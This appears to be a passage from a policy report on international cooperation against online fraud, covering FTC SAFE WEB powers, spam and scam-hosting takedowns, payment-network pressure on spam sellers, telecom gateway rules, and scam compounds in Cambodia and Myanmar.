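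The second power allows the FTC to gather new evidence for a foreign agency. It usually does this with a civil investigative demand, which is a binding order to produce documents or answer questions. The FTC can issue one without first asking a judge. The foreign agency applies in writing, and the FTC then considers whether that agency would help it in return, whether helping would harm the American public interest, and whether the conduct under investigation is likely to injure a significant number of people.

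If a British regulator wants to know who registered a phishing domain with an American company, it can ask the FTC instead of going through both countries' central authorities. The FTC demands the information from the registrar and passes the answer back to the regulator. It has used such demands to question registrars about spam and phishing, internet telephone companies about automated calls, and banks and payment processors about money laundering.

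By June 2023 the FTC had issued more than 140 demands in 67 investigations for 21 foreign agencies. That is about four investigations a year since the Act was passed. The FTC says the foreign agencies are in eight countries, but it lists ten jurisdictions, including Hong Kong. Its March 2026 statement to Congress has no newer count of demands.

A demand can have some effect even if the case ends before the recipient fully answers. In September 2018 the FTC sent six demands to American companies connected with viagogo, a ticket resale site that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority was suing. The company produced some information, which the FTC passed on. Before the FTC could force it to produce the rest, viagogo agreed to a British court order, and the FTC withdrew its demands. The FTC can also ask an American judge to order testimony when necessary, which it first did in 2014 for a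 Canadian investigation into mobile phone charges. The Canadian authorities later obtained more than $24 million in refunds.

The third power is jurisdiction over foreign conduct. American courts presume that a statute does not apply abroad unless Congress indicates otherwise. SAFE WEB states that the FTC can pursue foreign conduct if it causes reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States or if a material part of it takes place there. The operators of Sanctuary Belize, a scheme that took more than $100 million from people buying plots in a supposed luxury resort in Central America, argued that the FTC's law did not apply to them. The judge cited the Act in rejecting the argument. A law that covers foreign conduct does not by itself authorize anyone to seize foreign assets, so the Act allowed the FTC to sue in Maryland but not to seize a bank account in Belize.

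The same provision protects foreigners from American firms. In 2009 the FTC sued a California electronics seller that had posed as a British shop and sold to British customers, who then faced unexpected import duties and cancellation fees. No American consumer had lost anything. Such cases can still help American consumers, because the FTC will have a stronger claim on British help the next time it needs it.

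The Act also allows agencies to exchange staff. By 2023, 133 foreign officials from 41 jurisdictions had worked at the FTC, most of them for three to six months, and 15 FTC employees had worked at foreign agencies. The exchanges cover competition law as well as consumer protection, so not all of them are relevant to fraud. Their value is hard to measure, but working at the FTC probably helps foreign officials write better requests to it.

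Two less prominent provisions matter when a case reaches court. The FTC can keep certain foreign material and complaints confidential, and some agencies would not send them without that protection. It can also assign its lawyers to help the Department of Justice with litigation abroad.

The Act expires on 30 September 2027. Congress has renewed it twice, in 2012 and 2020, each time for seven years. In January 2026, the FTC was still asking Congress to remove the expiry date. If the Act lapses, the agency will lose its clear authority over foreign conduct and much of its ability to help other agencies. Those agencies would then have less reason to help the FTC.

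### HerbalKing in three countries

The HerbalKing case tested these arrangements soon after the Act was passed. HerbalKing was a spam operation that sold prescription drugs, weight-loss pills and supposedly herbal sex pills. Spamhaus, a non-profit that tracks spammers, ranked it the world's largest spam gang. The FTC received more than three million complaints about messages connected with it, and estimated that its botnet of 35,000 computers could send ten billion emails a day. Lance Atkinson, a New Zealander living in Australia, ran it with partners including his brother Shane in New Zealand and Jody Smith in Texas.

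Three agencies brought separate cases because no single country could reach everyone involved. Each agency used its own country's law against the people it could most easily reach, and the US SAFE WEB Act allowed the FTC to share its evidence with the other two.

| Agency | What it contributed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs | Searched addresses in Christchurch in December 2007 and seized computers | Penalties of NZ$100,000 each for Lance and Shane Atkinson and NZ$50,000 for an associate, Roland Smits |
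| US Federal Trade Commission | Traced the products and the money, and obtained an order in October 2008 that halted the operation and froze its assets | A default judgment of $15.15 million against Lance Atkinson, and a settlement with Smith |
| Australian Communications and Media Authority | Sued Lance Atkinson in the country where he lived | A penalty of A$210,000 in December 2009 |

The New Zealand case was the narrowest and produced the first penalty. The country's anti-spam law had taken effect only in September 2007 and prohibited unsolicited commercial messages whether or not they were deceptive. The department therefore had to connect the men to about two million emails that had reached New Zealand addresses in the last months of 2007, but did not have to prove anything about the pills. Lance Atkinson admitted his part, and the court imposed his penalty in December 2008.

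The largest award was probably the hardest to collect. When the FTC announced its judgment in November 2009, it said Atkinson had already paid the New Zealand authorities a little over US$80,000, which covered his penalty and costs. The American judgment was nearly 190 times as large, but Atkinson lived in Queensland and had not defended the case. Smith, who was within reach of an American court, gave up nearly all his assets in the settlement and pleaded guilty in a separate criminal case.

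Nobody can say how much spam the three cases prevented, because the American order came roughly a month before McColo lost its internet connection. Any count of the world's spam from that autumn reflects the effects of both events.

### The FTC's own takedown

In June 2009 the FTC sued Pricewert, a hosting company that served many spammers. Pricewert traded as 3FN and was registered in Oregon, with an address in Belize and servers in California. The FTC accused it of recruiting criminal customers and protecting them when others complained. According to the complaint, its servers controlled more than 4,500 malicious programs and held child sexual abuse images. The evidence included chat logs in which senior staff helped customers set up botnets.

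The FTC asked a federal court in San Jose for an ex parte order against the hosting company 3FN, as Microsoft would in the Waledac case eight months later. The agency argued that knowingly hosting such material and helping to run botnets were unfair business practices. The judge ordered the companies that connected 3FN to the internet to cut it off. In 2010 the court shut 3FN down permanently and ordered it to give up $1.08 million in profits. A court-appointed receiver took charge of selling its servers.

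An agency has some advantages over a private plaintiff in such a case. It does not have to post a bond or show that it was harmed itself, and it can choose a target because of the harm to the public. But the judge still hears only one side at first, as in the No-IP case, although the chat logs made the case against 3FN much stronger.

A year after the takedown, Cutwail, one of the botnets that had used 3FN's servers, was still sending spam from servers at other companies. The takedown removed a host that protected criminals, but other hosts soon offered the same protection.

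### Collecting the money

To turn a civil judgment into refunds, an agency has to find the defendant's assets and persuade a court with jurisdiction over them to release them. The FTC has told Congress that many foreign courts will not enforce a judgment that includes civil penalties.

The FTC's best example of recovering money from abroad took more than three years. In October 2012 it obtained an asset freeze against the debt relief scheme E.M.A. Nationwide. Canadian police then told the FTC they had seized more than $2 million covered by the freeze. The Department of Justice hired Canadian lawyers, and in February 2013 a Quebec court agreed to preserve the money while the American case continued. The FTC believes this was the first time a Quebec court had granted such help. The money reached the United States in December 2015, and victims received $1.87 million the following May. The case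 went well because police had already found the money, the two agencies knew each other and the court was willing to help.

Other results are harder to judge. The FTC won a judgment of more than $100 million over Sanctuary Belize. In August 2023 it began a first round of refunds, about $10 million to 1,198 investors, so the final share of the judgment repaid could be higher. In another case, the judgment against the Canadian marketer Jesse Willms and others was $359 million. The 2023 report presents this as a success for information sharing but does not include how much the defendants paid.

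In the same report, the FTC counts nearly $12 billion returned to victims in all its cases since 2017. Much of this came from defendants in the United States, so the total is weak evidence of how much can be recovered abroad. More than $14 million of it went to recipients in over 110 other countries, who benefited because an American court could reach the fraudsters or their money.

A 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the FTC to recover money. For about forty years, the agency had used Section 13(b) of its founding statute to obtain refunds in federal court, but the Supreme Court held unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the section permits injunctions but not orders to pay. In a later case, the FTC showed that customers had lost $18.2 million, but the judge ordered no compensation. Under the ruling, the FTC could still use Section 13(b) to disconnect a company like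 3FN but not to take its profits.

The FTC can still obtain refunds through settlements and under some of its specific rules, including a 2024 rule that prohibits impersonating a business or government agency. It reported more than $1.8 billion in redress for the 2025 financial year. Last year's settlement with a student debt relief operation, which often claimed a connection with the US Department of Education, required the defendants, two of whom were in Colombia, to hand over more than $1 million in assets. In its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the FTC accepts that the Supreme Court read the law correctly but asks Congress to change it.

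### Whether the cooperation reduces fraud

The FTC calls SAFE WEB indispensable. That may be right for the cases in which it was used, because without it the agency could not lawfully have given its files to the Australian or New Zealand investigators. But the number of requests and cases measures only how busy the agencies were. The FTC concedes that foreign agencies do not necessarily report back, so in many cases it does not know whether its help led to anything.

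The number of cases is also small. In March 2026 the FTC said it had brought about 150 cross-border enforcement actions in two decades, or seven or eight a year. American consumers filed more than 144,000 reports of cross-border fraud in the two years to June 2025, with losses above $1.5 billion. That is nearly 10,000 reports for each case in a typical year. One case can stop a scheme with thousands of victims, so the ratio makes enforcement look weaker than it is. Even so, most operators can expect that the FTC will never take them to court.

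Reported losses do not show an obvious benefit either. Americans reported losing $73 million to cross-border fraud in 2015 and $784 million in 2022. Losses might have grown faster without the networks, but nobody can tell from these figures because there is no comparable group of countries or frauds that the networks did not cover. The trend in unwanted calls looks more encouraging. Complaints to the FTC about them fell by more than 52 per cent between 2021 and 2025, and the agency gives its enforcement much of the credit, but carriers and handset makers were also blocking more calls in those years.

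The complaints miss much foreign fraud. The FTC counts a report as cross-border only if the victim gives both their own location and the fraudster's, and the two differ. In 2022, 39 per cent of reports lacked this information. Victims may also be wrong about where a fraudster is. The FTC has long known that many fake technical support calls come from India, yet only about 2 per cent of Americans who reported such scams in the two years to June 2025 named India. Around 42 per cent named the United States, and most of the rest gave no location. An investigator who searched the shared complaints for Indian call centres would therefore miss nearly all of their victims.

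The most serious weakness is the choice of partners. Of the 21 agencies for which the FTC has compelled evidence, 12 are Canadian or British, as are 23 of the 43 with which it has shared confidential files. Both countries are common sources of complaints, so this cooperation is useful. But between January 2019 and June 2023, Americans traced nearly a fifth of their cross-border complaints to India, Mexico, Nigeria, Jamaica and the Dominican Republic, and neither list includes an agency from those five countries. The FTC has memoranda of understanding with agencies in Mexico and Nigeria, so a signed agreement may be poor evidence of actual casework.

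China, together with Hong Kong and Macau, accounted for another quarter of the complaints. Of their agencies, only Hong Kong's communications regulator appears on the lists. In 2024, officials from China's market regulator met FTC staff during an ICPEN gathering in Washington and proposed an agreement to share information and help with enforcement. The FTC reports that no further engagement followed. Two thirds of the complaints about China concern online shopping, where an agreement between consumer agencies might help. The FTC had no direct dealings with agencies in Russia, Iran or North Korea in the two years to June 2025, and American law forbids it to give investigative help to Iran or North Korea.

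The FTC has responded by focusing on companies it can reach. It still sues foreign operators, but it prioritizes American companies that help them, such as payment processors and telephone carriers.

### AI impersonation

Cooperation on AI impersonation is less developed than cooperation on spam. The FTC's March 2026 statement to Congress on foreign fraudsters describes no joint case with a foreign agency against a group that used AI to impersonate people. Its AI cases concern companies that exaggerated what their own AI products could do. The agency also ran a public contest, which ended in 2024, for ways to protect people from cloned voices. It belongs to the Global Anti-Fraud Enforcement Network, ICPEN and UCENet, but the statement mentions no AI work by any of them.

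Congress has been considering how to coordinate American agencies first. According to *House advances bill putting ‘undermined’ FTC at center of scam-fighting efforts* (Bracken, 2026), a House subcommittee approved a bill in September that would have the FTC convene a task force on digital scams with the Department of Justice. The task force would include only American agencies, which would consult companies in several industries, including makers of generative AI applications. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, argued that word of a scam discovered by one agency never reaches another. Yvette Clarke, a senior Democrat, doubted that the FTC was still strong enough for the job. President Trump had dismissed its two Democratic commissioners, and the Supreme Court had upheld the dismissals.

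Existing powers could help with some AI fraud. If a British regulator traced a cloned voice to an account at an American AI company, it could ask the FTC to demand the customer's name and payment details, as other agencies have done for phishing domains. But the request would be useful only if the company had kept the records. If the fraudster had used an open-weight model, the regulator would have to start from the telephone line or the bank account instead.

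## Cutting off payments and the companies fraudsters depend on

Fraud operations need the services of lawful businesses such as telephone carriers and banks, known as intermediaries. These companies have offices, licences and honest customers to look after, so the authorities can act against them even when they cannot reach the fraudsters. Nobody has to identify the fraudsters first. A regulator can order an intermediary to drop a customer, fine it for ignoring warnings or make it refund victims, and companies whose names the fraudsters misuse can complain to it.

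The method works best when the service is hard for fraudsters to replace. When internet suppliers cut off the hosting company McColo in 2008, its customers had plenty of other hosts available. Researchers tried to find out which of the services spammers depend on had the fewest suppliers.

### Buying from spammers

For their 2011 paper *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues analysed nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010. They visited the sites, grouped pages that looked alike, and found that 45 sales operations used some 69,000 domains to sell pills, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. Most were affiliate programmes, which run the shops, take the payments and send out the goods. Spammers advertise for them and typically earn a commission of 30 to 50 per cent on each sale.

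One sale could involve half a dozen countries. On 27 October 2010 the Grum botnet delivered an advertisement for Viagra. Its link led to a domain from a Russian registrar, with a directory server in China and a web page hosted in Brazil. The payment page was hosted in Turkey, and the money went to Azerigazbank in Baku, Azerbaijan. Ten days later a packet of pills arrived from Chennai, India.

To find the banks, the researchers tried to buy from the shops 120 times, using a different prepaid Visa card for each order. They avoided prescription drugs and any software they didn't already have a licence for. The card issuer authorised 76 payments, 56 went through, and 49 orders arrived. Each Visa payment carries a number that identifies the shop's bank. The issuer gave the researchers its records, which showed only 13 banks.

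| Supplier | Share of the spam trade | Cost of a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar | NauNet, in Russia, had sold almost 40 per cent of the domains | Often less than $1 a domain when bought in bulk |
| Web host | Evolva Telecom, in Romania, hosted just over 10 per cent of the web servers | As little as $30 a month for a host that ignores complaints |
| Shop's bank | Azerigazbank served over 60 per cent, and three banks together over 95 per cent | Days or weeks of checks, plus set-up fees |

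Registrars were fairly concentrated too, but spammers could switch between them cheaply, whereas banks were few and slow to replace. The researchers kept buying for four months after the main study, and although many programmes changed banks in that time, they found only one new bank.

The 95 per cent figure is the share of spam that advertised shops using those three banks, not the share of sales, which the researchers could not see. Since they could not buy from every site, they also assumed that a programme used the same bank for all its sites. Their purchases supported this, with two exceptions.

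### Why losing a bank costs more than losing a domain

When a customer pays by card, the shop's bank asks the customer's bank, through Visa or Mastercard, to approve the payment. If the customer later disputes it and the shop has vanished, the shop's bank bears the loss. Many banks therefore refuse risky businesses such as online pharmacies. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes the terms for risky businesses that do find a bank. An ordinary shop may pay under 2 per cent of each sale in fees, while a middleman who takes risky clients may charge 10 per cent or more. Providers also commonly hold back 10 per cent of a risky shop's takings for 90 to 180 days to cover disputes and fines.

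Levchenko and colleagues put the damage from any intervention in terms of two costs:

business impact = cost of the replacement + revenue lost while waiting for it

Both are tiny for a domain, but the wait for a new bank account is expensive in itself. The researchers could find no provider that would open even an indirect account in less than five days. The shop may also forfeit the money held back. If daily sales are constant, a 10 per cent holdback over 90 to 180 days equals 9 to 18 days of sales, and five days without sales brings the loss to 14 to 23 days' revenue. McCoy and colleagues report that the holdback alone could exceed $1 million in many cases.

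Some programmes guarded against this. 33Drugs, for example, kept accounts at several banks at once so that it could move orders between them, but it had to pay for all of them. Mailien used one account at a time, which was cheaper, but the researchers' orders failed whenever it was between accounts.

*Click Trajectories* proposed that American banks stop paying the few foreign banks that served spammers, at least for certain kinds of online purchase. Test purchases could identify a new bank faster than a spammer could open an account there. American card issuers had already blocked some gambling payments this way. The alternative was to persuade the banks in Baku or Riga to drop the spammers' shops, but the researchers expected this to be slow, partly because the sales might be legal there.

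### What happened when brand owners complained

Visa and the brand owners put pressure on the shops' banks through the card network's own contracts. From June 2011, Visa's rules classified online pharmacies as high-risk and raised the fines for violations. A bank that signed up new high-risk online merchants now needed $100 million in equity capital. Around the same time, a White House official helped brand owners and payment companies agree on a complaints procedure. A brand owner buys something from a suspect site and sends the evidence to the card network, which finds the shop's bank and tells it to deal with the merchant or face a fine.

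McCoy and colleagues could watch the effects because they were still shopping. Over two years they placed 429 successful orders with 40 programmes, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling pirated software, and the payments went through 30 banks. They also obtained details of about 170 complaints. Nearly every account that received one disappeared within 30 days. The researchers then looked at where the next successful payment to the same programme went, and compared this with accounts that had closed without a known complaint:

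| Next successful purchase | After a complaint (48 accounts) | No complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| At the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| At a different bank | 69% | 45% |
| None | 21% | 18% |

Complaints clearly drove programmes from one bank to another, which took time and probably lost them their holdbacks. But the last row hardly differs between the two groups, so on this evidence a complaint did not make a programme much more likely to stop selling. The results differed between the two trades. Among software sellers, 6 of 16 accounts (38 per cent) had no successor after a complaint, compared with 18 per cent of accounts without a complaint. Among pharmacies, the figures were 13 per cent after a complaint and 18 per cent without. These are small numbers, and some programmes may have been turning away the researchers while still serving everyone else.

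The software sellers fared worse because one large manufacturer pursued all of them and complained again whenever a programme opened a new account. In November 2011 the programme OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Forum members soon reported that every such programme had shut. The campaign was a little less effective than this timing makes it look, because one of the four banks the software sellers had mainly used was caught up in a Baltic banking crisis that same month.

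Pharmacies had more money and more ways to adapt, though one affiliate complained in March 2012 that Visa was "burning us with napalm". When the study began, almost 90 per cent of their payments carried the correct code for drug sales. After Visa singled out those codes, pharmacies began to pose as grocers or cosmetics shops, and by the last two months of the study nearly 70 per cent of payments carried a false code. A software seller ran its payments through a car rental agency in Spain. Two others stopped selling the complaining manufacturer's products and kept their banks, because only a brand's owner could complain about sales of that brand.

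Sellers also tried to spot test purchases by telephoning customers or demanding a copy of their driving licence, but these checks hurt the sellers too. One affiliate reported that only about a tenth of orders went through after its programme began asking new customers for photo identification.

### Whether Visa's rules reduced spam

Edwards and colleagues suggested that Visa's rules may have caused the second break in their ten-year spam record, in June 2012, since spammers were reporting trouble with card payments about seven months after Visa announced the rules. The security company Symantec also noted a large drop in spam for drugs, the trade the rules targeted most directly.

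The dates do not clearly link the decline in spam to Visa's new rules. Spam was already falling a year before the rules, so they cannot explain the beginning of the decline. The June 2012 break came a year after they took effect and started with a brief spike. The Hermes-Carberp arrest and the Grum takedown also came that summer. The regression identifies when the pattern changed, but it has no variable for Visa's rules, so it cannot separate their effect from that of the brand owners' complaints, better filters or takedowns. After mid-2012, the spam trap data showed a continuing fall, while Spamhaus's records showed a short rise.

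A better test would compare spam for goods bought by card with spam that led to malware or fake login pages. If Visa's rules were responsible, the first kind should have fallen further. The drop in drug spam fits that prediction, but it doesn't show whether the spammers quit or switched to advertising something else. The evidence that payment pressure hurt the sellers is much stronger than the evidence that it reduced the amount of spam people received.

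### From PayPal to cryptocurrency

Damon McCoy and other researchers later used the same method against attack-for-hire sites. They made test purchases and reported the PayPal accounts that received the money, and PayPal closed the accounts. The sites had to keep opening new ones under other names. Some sites shut down, and others switched to Bitcoin.

The people selling attacks had mostly teenage customers with PayPal accounts, so Bitcoin was a poor substitute for PayPal. Several pill and software sellers had already tried Western Union, electronic cheques, PayPal or Bitcoin after losing their card accounts, but McCoy and colleagues heard of little success with the newer methods. The trade in attacks still survived, as the police seizures from 2018 onwards show.

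Sellers of fraud tools have less trouble getting paid in cryptocurrency, because their customers are criminals who already use it. RedVDS, which rented virtual machines to fraudsters, took payment mainly in Bitcoin and Litecoin, according to Decipher's *microsoft disrupts redvds cybercrime platform* (2026). Victims of investment fraud are often new to cryptocurrency, but the fraudster has weeks to teach them how to buy it. Card networks have no control over these payments once the money is converted to cryptocurrency.

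Companies can still interrupt cryptocurrency payments at several points. Exchanges convert the coins into ordinary money, and most large economies require them to identify their customers and watch for laundering. Bitcoin's payment record is public, so investigators can follow stolen coins to an exchange and ask it to freeze them. This works only if the exchange cooperates and receives the request before the thief withdraws the money.

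Investigators can also ask for stolen money to be frozen if it is held in stablecoins, digital tokens that keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. The large companies that issue stablecoins can freeze them at any address, even in a thief's private wallet. In November 2023 Tether froze about $225 million of its tokens that investigators had linked to a fraud syndicate in South-East Asia. Nobody can do this to Bitcoin, which has no issuer. A thief who expects a freeze can exchange stablecoins for another cryptocurrency within minutes, so freezing is most useful against large sums that haven't been moved.

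Thieves who want to avoid regulated exchanges can pay a broker to launder the money. These brokers are criminals themselves, so authorities need seizures and arrests to stop them. In June 2026 the FBI, Europol and other agencies seized the domain of AudiA6, a laundering service that ransomware gangs used, and arrested suspects (Palmer, 2026, *Ransomware Crypto Laundering Platform Taken Out by FBI and Europol*). A broker with many clients is a valuable target for the same reason Azerigazbank was, if the clients can't quickly find another broker they trust.

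### Paddle and the duty not to look away

Visa could punish banks because they had signed its contracts. Governments can impose similar duties by law. In the United States, the FTC treats a payment company that helps a fraud as a lawbreaker itself. Its telemarketing rule forbids giving substantial help to a seller while knowing, or deliberately avoiding finding out, that the seller is breaking the rule. The agency can also argue that processing payments for an obvious fraud is an unfair business practice.

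The FTC used both arguments against Paddle, a British payment company with an American subsidiary. Paddle resells other companies' software in its own name, so customers' card payments go to Paddle's merchant account. According to the FTC, this gave foreign operators of technical support schemes access to the American card system. The operators' customers included people who had seen false warnings that their computers were infected. In June 2025 Paddle agreed to pay $5 million and to stop processing payments for technical support companies that sell by telephone.

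This was a legal form of what the pill sellers had done when they hid behind somebody else's account. Without Paddle, each scheme would have needed its own bank, which would have seen that scheme's rate of disputed payments. The FTC could reach Paddle and recover some money even though the people behind the schemes were abroad. But a case like this comes years after the payments and requires evidence of what the company knew, so a processor that vets its clients carelessly but honestly may escape liability.

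### Foreign calls and the first American carrier

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, calls the first American carrier to accept a foreign call the gateway provider. Since 2023 its main rules for these companies have worked as follows:

- The gateway provider must list itself in a public database and describe how it keeps out illegal calls. Other American carriers must refuse its calls if it is not listed.
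- It must take reasonable steps to check the foreign company that sends it the calls.
- When investigators ask where a suspicious call came from, it must answer within 24 hours.
- If the FCC identifies a stream of illegal calls, it must block them and similar ones.
- If a call displays an American number and arrives without a digital signature, it must add one.

The signature shows which carrier let the call into the country, but not who made the call or whether that person may use the number, so a cloned voice can still call from what looks like a local number. But investigators can start from that carrier, the gateway provider, without needing answers from every foreign carrier along the route.

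Removal from the FCC's database works like the loss of a merchant account, because a carrier has no service to sell if no other company will connect to it. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies at once, but many had failed to complete their paperwork, so the total is not a count of fraudulent carriers. Complaints about unwanted calls have fallen since 2021, and the gateway rules are only one possible reason.

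### Who pays when a bank, carrier or platform fails

Other governments have gone beyond punishing companies that knowingly help. Britain makes banks share the loss even when they have done nothing wrong, while Singapore and Australia look at whether a company carried out specified duties:

| Place | Duties | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Banks must refund most consumers who were tricked into making a domestic transfer. Regulators expect carriers to block foreign calls that falsely show a British number. Platforms must assess and reduce the risk of fraud by users. | The sending and receiving banks, half each, up to £85,000 |
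| European Union | Banks in the euro area must check that the recipient's name matches the account. Platforms must act on reports of illegal content. | Mainly depends on whether the customer authorised the payment |
| Australia | A 2025 law lets the government require banks, carriers and platforms to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams. | A company that breaks its duties may have to compensate the victim |
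| Singapore | Banks must send alerts, delay risky changes to an account and offer an emergency lock. Carriers must filter texts for harmful links. Police can order platforms to act against scams. | For covered phishing cases, the bank if it failed in its duties, then the carrier, otherwise the victim |

Under the British rule, which took effect in October 2024, the receiving bank has a direct interest in finding money mules among its own customers. Before then, it stood to lose little by letting them open accounts. Banks can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. In the rule's first months, banks returned nearly nine tenths of the money lost in covered cases. This helps victims greatly, but it doesn't show how much fraud the rule prevented.

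Singapore's scheme applies when someone enters their login on a fake website and the thief then takes the money. It doesn't apply if a cloned voice persuades that person to make the transfer themselves, whereas the British scheme would normally cover such a transfer if it were domestic. Neither scheme was designed for a case like the Pine Bluff school district's. Britain's refunds cover consumers, very small businesses and charities, and Singapore's would exclude a payment that the finance director approved.

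The European name check might have helped in Pine Bluff by warning, before the transfer, that the account did not belong to the contractor. The check is cheap and automatic, and it works equally well whether a person or a language model wrote the email. A thief can get round it by opening an account in a very similar name or inventing a reason for the mismatch.

Many frauds begin with an advertisement or message on a platform, but platforms have faced fewer financial consequences than banks. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on rules that would let banks recover the money they refund to victims from platforms that knew about fraudulent content and left it up. In September 2025, Singapore's police ordered Meta to act against Facebook accounts and advertisements impersonating officials or face a fine of up to S$1 million. Having to repay victims would probably matter more to a company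 of Meta's size than a fine of that amount.

### When providers act together

When a company closes a fraudster's account, the fraudster may simply move to a competitor. After Microsoft acted against Fox Tempest's accounts on its systems, the group moved its signing service to virtual machines at other companies in February 2026.

Virtual machines suit fraudsters because they can send mail from one, abandon it and rent another. RedVDS rented them out for as little as $24 a month and offered machines in six countries, including the United States, Britain and Germany, so that its customers could appear local. Microsoft (2026) found that in one month more than 2,600 RedVDS machines sent an average of a million phishing messages a day to Microsoft's customers alone. Microsoft links the service to about $40 million in reported American losses and to break-ins at more than 191,000 organisations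 after September 2025. Some RedVDS customers also used AI tools to write messages or imitate people. Microsoft disrupted RedVDS in January 2026.

In September Microsoft and Google together took down a marketplace that sold virtual machines with free software. *Microsoft, Google took down $66 million cybercrime marketplace that sold virtual machines* (Cawley, 2026) attributes the result to "signal sharing". Companies that share signals tell one another about the accounts, addresses or software they have linked to a crime. This matters for virtual machines because the company renting out the computer may see only a paying customer, while the email provider sees the phishing. The $66 million figure describes the size of the marketplace and doesn't measure how much fraud the takedown prevented.

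Google had combined the same approach with court orders against IPIDEA, a network that routed its customers' traffic through other people's devices. A fraudster abroad can use such a network to look like an ordinary household in the victim's town. Lawfare reported that the orders took away the domains IPIDEA used to run and advertise the network. Google also shared its analysis of the code that put devices on the network, so other platforms could block it. The *Wall Street Journal* expected more than nine million Android devices to drop out. IPIDEA could easily buy new domains, but it would also have to rewrite its code to escape detection. That raises the cost of replacement, as the card networks did for the pill sellers.

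### Mistakes, costs and ways round

Intermediaries handle so many honest customers that even an accurate filter stops a lot of them. Suppose a bank processes ten million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. A system that catches 90 per cent of the frauds and wrongly flags only one honest payment in 1,000 will block 900 fraudulent payments and about 10,000 honest ones, so more than nine in ten of the payments it blocks are honest. The figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever fraud is rare.

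A false alarm usually does little harm if the bank only asks a question or delays the payment. British banks may hold a payment for up to four business days when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A delay can still ruin a house purchase, but it is far less serious than closing an account, which may leave somebody unable to receive wages or pay rent. Banks often give no reason for a closure, partly because they fear tipping off a criminal. Sharing signals can make a mistake worse, since several companies may act on the same wrong report. A quick hold followed by a review, with a person the customer can appeal to, would keep most of the benefit. Permanent closure and entry on a shared list should require stronger evidence than a hold.

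Compliance also costs money, which is hardest on small companies. Visa's requirement of $100 million in equity kept out reckless banks, but also any careful banks too small to qualify. A carrier with twenty employees has to meet much the same gateway rules as one with twenty thousand. When companies must refund victims, they may also refuse customers who look risky, such as recent immigrants with few documents or people who often send money abroad. The British scheme reduces this risk by splitting the cost between two banks and capping each claim, but the cap doesn't help applicants whom banks still reject.

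Fraudsters look for payment methods that the rules don't cover. Britain's refunds cover domestic bank transfers, so fraudsters have good reason to ask for cryptocurrency or a payment abroad, for which the receiving company owes no share of the refund. Some victims will comply, but others will give up when faced with an unfamiliar exchange or mention it to their bank, as the pill sellers' customers abandoned their orders when the shop asked for a driving licence.

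## Operators in countries that will not act against them

When a bank blocks a fraudulent payment, the fraudster can still try somebody else. Usually only the country where the fraudster lives can make an arrest, and some governments leave large fraud operations alone for years. A government may lack the police, money or control of its territory to act, its officials may take a share of the profits, or it may be able to arrest someone but refuse because a rival country is asking. Foreign governments need to know which of these problems they face, because training investigators achieves little if their commanders sell warnings of raids.

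### Weak, corrupt and hostile governments

Capacity is the main problem in Palau, a Pacific state with fewer than 20,000 inhabitants. The Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that the United States accuses of running scam compounds, obtained a 99-year lease on an island there for a luxury resort. In October 2025 the United States sanctioned the company holding the lease and its local helpers. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. and U.K. Take Largest Action Ever Targeting Cybercriminal Networks* describes the sanctions as support for Palau's efforts to keep such investors out. A government in this position has good reason to welcome evidence, money and visiting investigators.

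In eastern Myanmar, armed groups control much of the border with Thailand, so the central government could not carry out many foreign requests even if it wanted to. Other countries can still cut off what the scam compounds import. Thailand stopped supplying electricity to several border areas in February 2025, and that October SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink satellite terminals near suspected scam centres. Operators can buy generators and look for another internet connection, but both cost money.

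Cambodia's government controls its territory, but the United States alleges that powerful Cambodians have profited from the compounds. The United States sanctioned the tycoon Ly Yong Phat in 2024 and the senator Kok An in April 2026. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens, and the US Treasury alleged in 2019 that the leader of the group behind Dridex had worked for a Russian intelligence service. An American request to Russia for evidence against someone with such ties would mainly warn him.

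| Obstacle | What goes wrong | What other countries can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of capacity | Police cannot investigate, or an armed group holds the area | Provide evidence, money and investigators; cut off supplies from abroad |
| Officials who profit | Somebody warns the owners, or the police raid only their competitors | Put sanctions on owners and officials; take property held elsewhere; ask a government with more influence to press the case |
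| Political protection | The government ignores a rival's requests | Seize domains, servers and money in other countries; arrest suspects who travel; offer something in return |

### How a compound earns money and buys protection

No court has yet ruled on the American allegations against the Prince Group. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint in Rem* (2025) alleges that the group built and ran at least ten compounds in Cambodia. According to the complaint, migrants came for what they thought were ordinary jobs and ended up in dormitories behind high walls and barbed wire, where managers used violence to keep them working. The chairman, Chen Zhi, allegedly approved the beating of one person who had "caused trouble" but said not to beat the person to death.

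Chen kept a ledger of which buildings and floors handled each type of fraud at a compound called Mango Park. The types included fake online retail in Chinese and scripted chats for Europeans and Americans. Two "phone farms" used 1,250 telephones to control 76,000 social media accounts. Staff had written instructions to choose profile photographs of women who were not "too beautiful", so that the accounts would look genuine.

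A typical fraud began with a message that had apparently gone to the wrong number. After days or months of friendly conversation, the fraudster persuaded the victim to put money into a trading website that the group controlled. The site showed growing profits and paid out small withdrawals. When the victim tried to withdraw a larger sum, the site's staff demanded taxes or fees and eventually stopped replying.

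The Prince Group also needed helpers in the victims' country. Between May 2021 and August 2022, a network in New York used the bank accounts of shell companies in Brooklyn and Queens to move more than $18 million from over 250 American victims, roughly $70,000 each. The FBI could act against this part of the operation without help from Cambodia, and it took down the network in 2022, but the compound the network served could recruit other helpers.

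Prosecutors allege that the group's executives paid officials to warn them of raids. One executive ran what the company called "risk control", which meant monitoring investigations and bargaining with foreign police. In 2019 that executive bought a yacht worth more than $3 million for a senior official of a foreign government. Another official received luxury watches and helped Chen get a diplomatic passport, which Chen used to visit the United States in April 2023. According to the complaint, the group also had corrupt arrangements with Chinese police and state security officers.

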